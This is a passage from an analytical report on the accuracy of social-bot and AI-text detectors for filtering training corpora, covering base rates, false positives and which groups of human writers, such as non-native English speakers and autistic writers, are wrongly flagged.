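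They also object that the two studies used different versions of Botometer, so the jump from 9.9% to 51.8% may have nothing to do with the followers. *Botometer 101* likewise warns that results from different versions are usually not comparable. This is a fair defence of the earlier study, but it means a software update could greatly change how many authors a filter removes, even if the threshold stays the same.

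People who rarely post contribute little to a corpus, so a second sample is more relevant. Another research team ran Botometer on 5.1 million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines and flagged 197,971, just under 4%. The team shared its list, and Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 accounts from it at regular intervals. Eleven no longer existed. Of the other 121, they judged 116 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician in California and a medical student in Rwanda. The remaining five used some automation, but none spread vaccine-critical material. One posted Dutch research jobs and another retweeted anything with #GreenEnergy.

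Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots, 88% of the sample would be human. If the sample is representative, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 of some 5 million human accounts, a false positive rate of just under 4%. Although that rate is low, nearly all the accounts it flagged were human because there were so few bots.

Two other teams whose work Gallwitz and Kreil cite had similar results. One checked 500 random users from a debate about face masks and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29. The other checked 68 accounts that Botometer had flagged in a sample of 675 and found that 67 were people.

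*Botometer 101* says some critics pick small sets of accounts with many errors to argue that no detector works. That criticism applies to Gallwitz and Kreil's claim that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", since they tested only one tool. It doesn't explain the vaccine result, because they chose those accounts by position in a list. *Botometer 101* acknowledges that the tool sometimes performs poorly on inactive accounts.

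### Scores that drift across the threshold

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to German and American politicians, openly automated bots in German and English, and a mixed set that Botometer's developers had labelled and used for training. The politicians and openly automated bots were deliberately easy cases. A randomly chosen bot had a higher average score than a randomly chosen human 85% of the time, compared with 94% in the developers' earlier tests.

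They then reweighted the data so that 15% of the accounts were bots. At a threshold of 0.76, precision was 59% and recall was 20%. Botometer therefore flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, but a filter with these error rates would only reduce the share of bots from 15% to about 13%. Results were worse for the German politicians, partly because of language.

Many accounts also changed sides during the three months. The table shows how many had scores both above and below 0.76 at some point.

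| Accounts | Share that crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Newly collected bots | 27.2% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% |
| Bots labelled by Botometer's developers | 13.9% |
| German politicians | 7.4% |
| Humans labelled by Botometer's developers | 3.1% |
| US politicians | 0.6% |

Botometer scores an account using its latest posts and mentions, so the score can change even when the same person or program still runs the account. A filter could therefore keep an author in March and remove the same author in May. Averaging the scores over many days would help, but most corpus builders have only one copy of an archive, so they get a single score for each account and can't see how much it would vary over time.

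Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that version 4 of Botometer performs better overall than version 3, which they tested. But version 4's training data include "kaiser", a set of politicians and bots that appears to come from their study. If so, good results on those accounts no longer show how well the detector handles unfamiliar ones.

### How many of the removed authors would be human?

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) tested the second version of Botometer on 3,000 accounts drawn from about 14 million active English-speaking users, with 300 from each tenth of the bot-score range. With four volunteers, they labelled the accounts by looking at each profile for about half a minute. The detector had a false positive rate of 15% and missed 11% of the bots.

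The table applies these rates to 10,000 accounts at different base rates.

| Base rate | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision | Bots among accounts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,335 | 1,275 | 51% | 2.2% |
| 9% | 801 | 1,365 | 37% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 445 | 1,425 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 89 | 1,485 | 6% | 0.1% |

If 15% of the accounts are bots, about half of the removed authors are human, and if only 5% are bots, about three in four are human. The filter removes most of the bots, but it also removes 15% of the human authors at every base rate, even when there are few bots to remove. At a base rate of 15%, the detector would classify 85.6% of all accounts correctly, compared with 85% for labeling every account human.

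These base rates are plausible for Twitter. The 9% and 15% are the limits of Varol and colleagues' estimate, while Twitter's 2014 estimate was 5% to 8.5% of its users. But the definitions differ. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*, Kai-Cheng Yang explained that Twitter was counting spam and false accounts, which only partly overlap with what Botometer looks for.

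The error rates are uncertain too. Two people labelling the same account agreed only 75% of the time, so some of the detector's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Varol and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of accounts from every part of the score range, although most real accounts have low scores. The sample therefore contains too many people with borderline scores, and the false positive rate for a typical user may be below 15%. But they also dropped accounts that the annotators couldn't decide on, which probably made the test easier.

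Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. *Botometer 101* gives an example in which 10% of the accounts above a certain score are human. The precision is therefore 90%, but the paper calls this a false positive rate of 10%.

### Choosing a threshold without the base rate

A corpus builder might hope to avoid most false positives by choosing a better threshold. But the threshold that produces the fewest errors also depends on the base rate. If p is the base rate and "data" means everything the detector knows about an account, the detector should flag the account when

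p × P(data | bot) > (1 − p) × P(data | human)

If half of all accounts are bots, an account is more likely to be a bot than a human when its data is more common among bots than among humans. If 15% are bots, the data must be more than 5.7 times as common among bots, and if 5% are, more than 19 times. Botometer's automation probability uses the same reasoning.

Many studies estimate the base rate by choosing a threshold and counting the accounts above it. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular, because the right threshold depends on the base rate. Researchers who expect many bots can choose a low threshold and find many. Among the German parties' followers, 67% are classified as bots at a threshold of 0.5 and 51.8% at 0.76. Keeping the default threshold doesn't help, because it reflects the mix of bots and humans in the training data.

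There is a way out if the builder knows the detector's error rates at the chosen threshold:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

If a detector has the 2017 error rates from Varol and colleagues and flags 22.4% of accounts, the estimated base rate of bots is 10%. This estimate is valid only if those error rates hold for the accounts in question. In the vaccine data, Botometer flagged just under 4% of accounts. With a false positive rate of 15%, it would have flagged about 15% even if there were no bots, so the formula gives a negative base rate. The 2017 error rates clearly don't apply to those accounts and that version of the tool.

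A builder would therefore have to label a random sample from each site, including accounts the detector did not flag. A thousand accounts would be enough for a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate. Recall is harder to measure because, if 2% of accounts are bots, the sample will contain only about 20.

### Accounts run by language models

Most of the accounts in these tests date from before chatbots became common, and Cresci and colleagues accept that newer, AI-powered bots evade current detectors. Tests on simulated accounts show how much accuracy may fall. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), Bu, Zhang and colleagues ran ten detectors on 1,000 simulated accounts operated by a language model, mixed with 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20. They report F1 scores of 60% to 70% for detectors that use an account's network of contacts, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets.

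When half the accounts are bots, flagging every account gives an F1 score of 67%. The detectors did better than a comparison with that score suggests, because their accuracy was between 60% and 77%, and guessing would give 50%. But if a detector correctly classifies 70% of bots and 70% of humans on a site where 5% of accounts are bots, only 11% of the accounts it flags would be bots, and it would remove 30% of the human authors.

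The comparison with older datasets exaggerates the fall. It leaves out TwiBot-22, where the same kinds of detector had F1 scores of only 45% to 58%, partly because bots are rarer in that dataset. The high scores also came from training and testing on the same collection, whereas the detectors tested on the simulated accounts had been trained on TwiBot-22. The best detector trained on TwiBot-22 still scored between 81% and 87% on three earlier simulations of accounts run by language models.

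Some bot accounts that use language models are still fairly easy to detect and others are not, and nobody knows which kind real operators mostly use. TRACE-Bot reached 98% accuracy on real Twitter bots that used language models, but that was on a benchmark it had trained on. This uncertainty matters less for an archive that ends before 2022 than for text collected since then.

### Do high scores predict anything?

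Botometer's scores could still be useful if accounts with high scores behave differently from the rest. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) examines the accounts that people looked up with the tool between September 2020 and June 2023. Elmas works at the Indiana University institute that runs Botometer. Removing bulk searches by researchers and programs left 834,749 accounts. Their median score was 0.35, and 16.5% scored 0.8 or more.

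In August 2026, Elmas checked whether 5,000 of these accounts were still on the platform. The estimated share of suspended accounts ranged from 6.5% to 23.3% across the score bands and generally rose with the score. He also found that 12% of the lowest-scoring accounts and nearly 29% of the highest-scoring ones had posted the same text more than once in a 1% sample of public tweets.

The scores therefore carry some information about spam or automation, but neither suspensions nor duplicate posts can give a false positive rate. Even in the band with the most suspensions, more than three-quarters of the accounts were still not suspended at least three years after someone looked them up. Some of those may be bots that the platform missed, and some suspended accounts may belong to people who broke other rules. The duplicate figures have similar problems, because a 1% sample misses most repeated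 posts and people sometimes repeat themselves.

A stricter threshold might not help much either. Elmas also measured the share of accounts that disappeared from the tweet sample after somebody checked them. This share rose with the bot score until about the middle of the scale, then levelled off, and the suspension rate followed a similar pattern. By these measures, accounts scoring 0.9 were not much more suspicious than accounts scoring 0.6.

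People's suspicions added information that the bot score lacked. Of 801 accounts that at least five people had looked up on a single day, 22.3% were later suspended, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all looked-up accounts. The odds of suspension were still 2.28 times as high after Elmas adjusted for the bot score, followers, number of posts, political content and date. This fits the DartPost experiment, where accounts that several participants reported were more likely to be bots. However, people may also have reported to Twitter the accounts they distrusted, and those reports could have led to suspensions.

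Botometer's website also let people say whether an account was a bot, a human or a mixture. People chose "human" in 3,528 of 5,710 responses, and most of the explanations for that answer were that the account belonged to the respondent or somebody they knew. These people chose to respond, so their answers can't be used to calculate an error rate. They could check an account's score and object to it, but people whose posts an author filter removes from a corpus would probably never find out.

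## Can AI-text detectors do the job when account data are missing?

AI-text detectors need only a page's wording, so a corpus builder can run them without account data. They can roughly estimate how much of a large crawl is machine-written, but the free ones misclassify many individual pages. Even a detector that identified machine writing perfectly would not detect deception.

### How the two main kinds work

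Zero-shot detectors use existing language models and need no labelled examples of machine text. They rely on the tendency of machine text to be predictable. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprise.

Surprise alone is a poor guide, because a person's recipe can be very predictable and a chatbot's story about an odd subject can be full of unlikely words. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, corrects for this by using two closely related models. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, explain its formula, which in words is:

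score = average surprise of the text's tokens ÷ average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions

The score is the first number divided by the second. The first is the average surprise of one model at the tokens in the text. The second, the cross-entropy, is a baseline for how hard the passage is to predict. Both models predict the next token at each point in the text, and the cross-entropy is the average surprise that one model would give to tokens drawn from the other's predictions, whichever token actually comes next. If the average surprise is 2.4 and the baseline is 3.0, the score is 0.8. If a person had written about the same subject with an average surprise of 3.3 and the same baseline, the score would be 1.1. Low scores suggest machine text, and the cutoff in Cui and colleagues' tests was about 0.80.

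Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. Pangram sells one and has released a smaller open version, which Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested at length in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Pangram built the open version by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on human texts, AI-edited texts and wholly AI-generated texts. The machine examples came from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier scores a text for AI involvement, and the user chooses the thresholds. Like a bot detector, it can learn shortcuts from the way its examples were collected.

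### Nearly a quarter of web pages

Visokay and colleagues applied these detectors to 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text, taken from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimated that 23.6% of such pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

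The estimate for machine text was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov. Sites that few others link to had more machine text than the most central sites (27.5% against 11.6%).

The raw share of flagged pages would be misleading because the detectors make errors. To measure false positives, Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. To measure recall, they used labelled collections of machine text. They then estimated the error rates and the share of machine text together, using a statistical model in which the false positive rate could vary with a page's language, length, domain type and position in the web's network of links.

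They checked the assumption about old pages with Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. So the open version's flags on old pages were almost certainly errors and not early machine text.

The estimate has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which understates the uncertainty. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, either machine text has become more common or the detector has become worse at recognising human text. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates changed only once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of the model with this assumption gave results between 22.3% and 24.2%, and a version with constant error rates gave 27.7%. But in a smaller pilot, where the false positive rate could drift gradually, the result fell to between 9% and 22%. The rapid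 growth of machine text is well supported, but the exact level depends partly on an assumption about error rates that can't be tested with these data.

### Errors by site, length and language

The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On English pages from before 2022, the false positive rate was 4.5% for the open Pangram model and 3.0% for Binoculars. The table shows how these rates varied.

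| English pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Pages with English and another language are not in the table. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of them, and Binoculars 2.8%.

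A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on one collection of human texts gives the same rate elsewhere only if the other texts are similar, and ordinary web pages evidently were not. The open Pangram model's false positives also clustered on particular sites, which Visokay and colleagues take as a sign that the detector was reacting to site templates more than to the writing. That might also explain the result for bilingual pages, since the language labels can count menus and footers, and some of these pages may be English articles inside a foreign-language template. A filter that makes such errors could remove most of the pages from a site whose template triggers the detector, even if the average false positive rate is low.

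A builder could require both detectors to flag a page before removing it. Their mistakes on old pages were independent, and they both flagged only 0.3% of the old pages that both had checked. But in the most recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open Pangram model flagged, so this rule would miss most machine text. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of texts with AI involvement on benchmarks, but the statistical model suggests that it does little better than chance on real web pages.

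Outside English, Binoculars caught only 15.1% of the machine texts in a benchmark. Visokay and colleagues decided this was not worth the computing time on millions of pages, so they used it only on pages with some English. The open Pangram model caught 36.3% of the same texts, which would still leave most of the machine text in the corpus. These figures may not apply to most languages, because more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the test collections covered.

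Pangram 4 did far better. It had almost no false positives on old pages and caught 70.8% of the non-English machine texts. The published overlaps between detectors imply that it also caught about 87% of the machine texts in RAID, a large English benchmark. If these rates hold on current pages, it could remove most machine text while discarding very little wholly human writing. But the false-positive rate may not hold, because old web pages may resemble the human examples that Pangram trained it on, and the test didn't cover people who write differently now or use AI to edit. Price is also an obstacle for a general-purpose corpus, which starts from billions of pages. Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues ran the detector only on a sample, partly with free credits from the company.

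### What a strict limit costs

Cui and colleagues measured how much machine text a detector can catch while flagging no more than 0.1% of human texts. They set the thresholds on 3,000 human texts from RAID and tested recall on 600 machine texts. Some of the machine texts were unaltered, and others had changes that can fool detectors, such as paraphrasing or misspellings.

Binoculars caught 75.5% of the unaltered machine texts but only 41.3% of the whole set. It caught almost none of the texts with invisible spaces or with letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers wouldn't notice these changes, but the changes break words into unusual tokens and make the text seem less predictable. Cleaning up the characters first raised overall recall to 50.5%. NormDetect, which also adds a small classifier for each type of text, such as reviews or recipes, reached 55.5%. In a separate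 check, it wrongly flagged 8 of 7,521 human texts.

The best detector that met the researchers' limits for every type of human text still missed nearly half of the machine texts. A trained classifier, DeBERTa-v3, caught 82.8%, but the researchers could not rule out a false positive rate above 1% for at least one type of human text. The choice of scoring models also matters. When Cui and colleagues replaced the Falcon models in Binoculars with the newer Gemma-4-12B pair, recall fell to 1.3%, even after the clean-up.

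Most people who publish AI text on ordinary websites probably don't try to hide it, so the result for unaltered text applies better to them. People who run fake accounts have more reason to disguise the text. A strict limit would therefore tend to catch people who don't disguise AI text and miss some of those it is most important to filter out.

An earlier audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025) also found large differences between detectors. According to the summary in Kirichenko's *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), they tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from everyday genres. Open detectors mistook up to 78% of the human texts for machine text. When they limited false positives to 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still find machine text. Good results for one detector therefore may not hold for others.

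### How the assignment changes the verdict

Writing conditions also affect how machine-like a text looks. Kirichenko tested this in Russian by giving four language models the same 45 writing tasks with three kinds of instructions. One was neutral, one set strict editorial rules, and one asked the model to avoid typical features of AI writing. All 1,079 texts came from language models, so human versus machine authorship could not explain any difference between versions of the same task.

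He scored the texts with an index of style features, a trained classifier, a zero-shot measure of predictability and a language model as judge. Instructions to avoid typical AI features made the texts score as less machine-like on the first three measures but more machine-like with the judge. Strict editorial rules made texts score as more machine-like on the style index and the classifier. The average changes were small, at 3.3 points or less on the index's 100-point scale and about half a point on the judge's scale. They would matter mainly for texts near a threshold.

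The classifier's errors on human texts varied much more. Kirichenko split the documents into training and test groups in 18 ways, for example by leaving out one genre or one source. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% of human texts in the median split and 31% in the worst. For academic prose, the figures were 6.6% and 52%.

Formatting could also reverse the classifier's result. In one machine-written document, removing the marks for bold text didn't change any characters in the cleaned text, but the software no longer recognised some lines as headings. The estimated probability of machine authorship fell from at least 97% to at most 23%. These were Kirichenko's own tools, not commercial detectors, so the numbers don't carry over to Pangram. But corpus builders also use software to decide what counts as a heading, a menu or main text, and a change in that software could change which authors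 a detector removes, even if the detector stays the same.

### Estimating a share and judging a page

If Visokay and colleagues can correct for all these errors, it might seem that a corpus builder could do the same. But their correction fixes only the total. Suppose 330 of 1,000 English pages contain machine text, and a detector catches 72% of them, as the open Pangram model did on RAID. Suppose it also flags 4.5% of the 670 human pages, as that model did on old English pages. It would flag 238 machine pages and 30 human ones, or 26.8% of the total. The standard correction, which also gives the base rate of bots, then recovers the true share:

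(26.8% − 4.5%) ÷ (72% − 4.5%) = 33%

This works because false positives and missed machine pages partly cancel out in the total. A filter would still make both mistakes, deleting the 30 human pages and keeping 92 machine pages, and the formula doesn't identify any of those pages.

Clustered errors also matter less for an estimate than for a filter. Visokay and colleagues sampled pages from 505,974 sites, so a few sites with unusual templates hardly affect the average. But if a filter removed those sites' pages, an accurate average would not help their owners.

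Disputes over single texts can be impossible to settle. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues report that the writer denies using AI and that the organisers had not reached a conclusion. Few corpus builders could investigate even one page this way.

A compromise is to judge a whole batch of documents at once. In SynthSentry, Myakala and colleagues compare a batch with human text from before chatbots, using the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and how closely three small language models agree on how predictable the text is. Errors on individual documents partly average out. The builder can drop the most suspicious batches, but this also discards any human writing in them. The tests couldn't show whether dropping batches helps, because they were small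 and contaminated training data did not make the resulting model less accurate.

### Does ordinary curation already remove machine text?

A builder could skip detection if the usual filters for spam and low quality already removed machine text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anti-AI in the Wild* using pages of generated nonsense, which some website owners who object to AI companies serve in an endless series to trap crawlers. They found hundreds of these pages in Common Crawl and one in a search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents. FineWeb's language filter had classified that page as English with 98.5% confidence.

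One page will not harm a model, and the standard web pipelines removed at least 93% of the nonsense that the researchers generated with two of these programs. But they removed it mainly because of its format. Most pages from a third program, which had a more ordinary layout, passed two of the three pipelines. Code with deliberate errors passed a standard code filter about as often as real code. If filters can't reliably detect nonsense, they are unlikely to stop a fluent article written by a chatbot.

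Ordinary curation may even increase the share of machine text. By Visokay and colleagues' estimates, keeping only English pages would raise it from about 24% to 33%. They also estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain machine text, compared with 15% of those with fewer than 150, so removing short pages could raise the share further. This difference is less certain because detectors are weakest on short texts. Deduplication and quality scoring could raise or lower the share. Builders can avoid the problem by using old crawls, but these contain nothing about recent events.

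### Machine-written text and inauthentic authors

AI-text detectors can help prevent model collapse, which depends on whether text is machine-written, not on whether its author is honest. They are much less useful against distorted opinion. Even an accurate detector would miss paid trolls and would pass a human-written state newspaper article copied by a hundred fake accounts. Deduplication is more likely to catch those copies, but it would not distinguish them from copies shared by a hundred sincere people.

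Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag people who write honestly with AI help. The 24% estimate counts both pages that a model wrote and pages that it only edited, so it isn't the share of pages without a human author. Visokay and colleagues also tested the detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with language models. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. The language models had produced a median of 77% of the tokens, so many of those flags are reasonable. But the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words. Some groups of writers, such as people who use AI to correct their English, may be more exposed to this error.

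Detectors are also a poor substitute for account data on social media, where inauthentic accounts matter most. The open Pangram model needs at least 50 words, which is more than many posts and comments contain. A long comment thread may reach that minimum, but the detector then gives everyone in the thread a single score.

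## Which human writers are wrongly flagged most often?

Among writers wrongly flagged by detectors that judge wording, the best-documented group is people who write in English as a second language. In some tests, these detectors wrongly flag them far more often than native speakers, but in others the rates are nearly the same. There is less evidence on detectors that judge whole accounts, and much of it describes the people wrongly flagged without measuring how often this happens.

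### People whose accounts look automated

Varol and colleagues measured Botometer's false positive rate at 15% and examined a sample of the accounts whose Botometer classification differed from the human label. The wrongly flagged users included people who tweeted in several languages, people who were unusually active, and people whose tweets came from apps connected to other platforms. Organisations and promotional accounts also caused errors.

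People who tweet in several languages may be flagged partly because Botometer's features included the number and mix of languages among the accounts a person interacted with, and that mix is probably wider for them. Other features, such as counts of verbs and adverbs, work differently from one language to the next. Very active people may be flagged because they tended to retweet a lot, which takes less effort than writing, and many bots also retweet a lot. Cross-posting apps and the scheduling tools that organisations use may also trigger flags because software publishes the posts, even when a person wrote them.

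Varol and colleagues give the 15% for all human accounts, with no separate rate for any of these groups. Their sample also left out occasional users, because each account needed at least 200 tweets in total and 90 in the three months of the study. In later tests, Botometer often flagged people who rarely posted, so the list is incomplete. The developers added a score that ignores language-dependent features, but in the later tests Botometer still did worse on German politicians and had high error rates for journalists.

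### Russians who write in English

Some detectors look for accounts that take part in state influence campaigns, whether or not the accounts are automated. In *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2019) tested one that used only the wording of Reddit comments. They trained it to tell sentences by 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency from sentences in random Reddit comments, and it was right about 74% of the time.

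They then ran it on English sentences by two groups of ordinary users, self-identified Russians and people who said they came from English-speaking countries. The researchers assumed none of these users belonged to a campaign, so they counted every flag as a false positive. They also tried a version that replaced each name of a person, place or organisation with a generic tag, in both training and testing. The last two rows of the table cover only sentences with one of the ten names most common in the campaign's comments, such as Trump, Hillary, Russia or Bitcoin.

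| Sentences | Flagged, names visible | Flagged, names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Russian users | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Users from English-speaking countries | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| Russian users, with a common campaign name | 70.1% | 56.6% |
| Users from English-speaking countries, with a common campaign name | 54.5% | 52.0% |

Masking the names cut the gap between the two groups from 25 points to under 8 and lowered accuracy by little more than one point. Most of the gap therefore came from what the Russian users wrote about. The rest presumably came from grammar and word choice. Topic also affected native speakers, whose sentences were much more likely to be flagged if they mentioned Trump or Bitcoin.

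These rates are for single sentences. A filter would have to combine them into a decision about each account, which could widen the gap. If it removed accounts with more than half of their sentences flagged, it would remove a typical Russian user and keep a typical native speaker.

All the campaign examples came from one Russian organisation, and the random comments probably included few by Russians, so the classifier could use signs of a Russian author as evidence of a campaign. Crothers and colleagues expect the same problem for speakers of other languages if their governments run campaigns in English. They suggest adding genuine comments by non-native English speakers to the training data.

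### People who write like the culprit

Authorship attribution compares a text with samples from several candidate authors and picks the closest match. Investigators use it to find sock puppets that belong to the same person. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) audited the method on Reddit users who had stated their native language, gender or year of birth. For each candidate, they trained a classifier on about 5,000 words of older comments and tested it on ten newer ones. Each test had 4, 8 or 16 candidates.

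When the true author was among the candidates, the researchers found no significant difference in error rates between native and non-native speakers, between genders, or between people born around 1970 and around 2000. Most errors involved comments in which people departed from their usual style, which anyone may do. The mix of candidates made no difference to accuracy either. But the non-native speakers were mostly fluent, long-term Reddit users, so the result may not hold for beginners.

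The researchers then removed the true author from the candidates, so the classifier had to pick the wrong person. In most of these tests, it tended to pick someone from the true author's group. For example, it attributed women's comments to other women more often than to men. For non-native speakers, the tendency was stronger when the non-native candidates shared a first language.

A search for sock puppets in a large archive is more like the second test than the first, because the operator's other accounts may not be in it. If the operator is a Russian troll, a false match is more likely to be another Russian. So a method can have equal error rates in an ordinary benchmark and still put one group at greater risk when used to investigate a particular campaign.

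### English learners

The best-known result on AI-text detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

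The essays that all seven detectors flagged were more predictable than the rest, which suggested that limited vocabulary was the cause. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the average rate at which the detectors flagged them fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to 56.7%.

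The experiment shows that word choice can cause false positives, but the 56-point gap is a poor estimate for current detectors. The samples were small, most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, and the two groups differed in age and assignment as well as language.

Later results conflict. Kirichenko reports that Stowe and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen detectors and found that they labeled essays by English learners as machine-generated more often. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites later work by Jiang and colleagues in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native speakers.

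*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) judged the early evidence insufficient, partly because Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, had reported no such bias on longer texts. Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that Turnitin found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words. Turnitin was reporting on its own product, but many detectors have trouble with short texts. Its finding is not very reassuring about comments and social media posts, most of which are under 300 words.

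A study of short letters to a dermatology journal was also reassuring. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, describe their comparison of letters by American authors with letters from three Asian countries where English is not the main language. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After ChatGPT polished the letters, detectors marked 75% to 85% as AI-generated, regardless of the authors' language background. Du and Koga object that working in the United States doesn't make somebody a native speaker. Including non-native speakers in the American group could hide a difference between the groups, but it doesn't change the low error rate on the original letters.

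Equal error rates on unaided writing therefore don't protect non-native speakers if they polish their English with AI more often than others do.

### Non-native academic writing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used far more data, taken from documents that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing company, mainly academic papers and admissions essays. Of these, 104,752 dated from 2018 to 2022 and so almost certainly contained no chatbot text. The table shows how often seven of the paper's thirteen detectors flagged these documents before and after a native speaker edited them.

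| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The detectors' results differ partly because of how the researchers set them up. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and called anything above 0.5 machine-written. If a detector flags every document, that threshold is useless for it, regardless of who wrote the text. The near-zero rate for Binoculars is also doubtful, because the published conversion gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, whereas low Binoculars ratios normally suggest machine text. The paper's figures also vary between tables, with another table giving 88.3% for RADAR on the original documents.

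The study has no comparison group of native authors, so it can't show whether non-native authors are wrongly flagged more often. Its strength is that it compares each document before and after editing, which keeps the author and content the same. If non-native phrasing were the main cause of false positives, editing by a native speaker should reduce them. It did for MAGE and RADAR, but it increased them for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. Heavier editing generally produced larger changes in the same direction. Professional editing may therefore lower an author's risk of being wrongly flagged by one detector while raising it for another.

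### Dialect, age and ethnicity

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covered more groups, testing four free detectors on human texts from 41 subgroups. The table gives the false positive rates of Desklib, the detector that best separated human from machine essays. Each rate is one minus the published recall on human texts, which is the share that Desklib correctly recognised as human.

| Type of text | Group | Desklib false positive rate |
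|---|---|---|
| Student essays | English learners | 23% |
| Student essays | Not English learners | 15% |
| Student essays | Students with a disability | 19% |
| Student essays | Students without a disability | 16% |
| Student essays | American Indian or Alaskan Native | 35% |
| Student essays | Asian or Pacific Islander | 18% |
| Student essays | White | 14% |
| Student essays | Black or African American | 13% |
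| Blog posts | Teenagers | 8% |
| Blog posts | People in their 40s | 20% |
| Short messages | African American English | 80% |
| Short messages | Singaporean English | 74% |
| Short messages | Standard American English | 65% |

The comparison for English learners is better than Liang's because both groups wrote for the same kind of school assessment and each contributed about 4,000 essays. The gap is much smaller, at 8 percentage points, but learners still had about one and a half times as many false positives. The highest rate in any ethnic group, 35%, comes from only 184 essays. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but a few schools or essay topics might.

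Desklib flagged Black students' essays about as often as white students'. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Both results can be true, because teachers also accuse students without using a detector, and may use other detectors.

Among short messages, the form of the text seems to matter more than the dialect. Desklib flagged about two-thirds of human-written messages even in standard American English. The three sets of messages came from different collections, so differences in their flag rates may not be due to dialect alone. ZipPy, which measures how well a text compresses alongside known AI text, flagged only 1% or 2% of the same messages, but it also missed nearly all the machine-written ones. Choosing ZipPy to protect dialect speakers would make the filter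 nearly useless on their messages and very harmful on essays, where ZipPy flagged most of the human texts.

### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported false accusations of using AI, and some attribute them to a formal or repetitive style. Chambers and Kelley tested this with OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text. They compared posts from 13 Reddit communities for autistic people with posts from 12 general communities, taking one post per user. To remove the effect of length, they cut 33,216 posts to 300 words each.

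The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism communities and 1.2% of the others. After adjustment for date and several features of style, posts from the autism communities had 50% higher odds of being flagged. A filter with these error rates would remove only about five more posts per thousand from the autism communities than from the others.

Some people in the autism communities are not autistic and some in the general communities are, which probably makes the measured difference too small. But the communities also discuss different subjects, and the detector may have responded to those. Some of the newer posts could also be machine-written.

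### Writers in Kazakh

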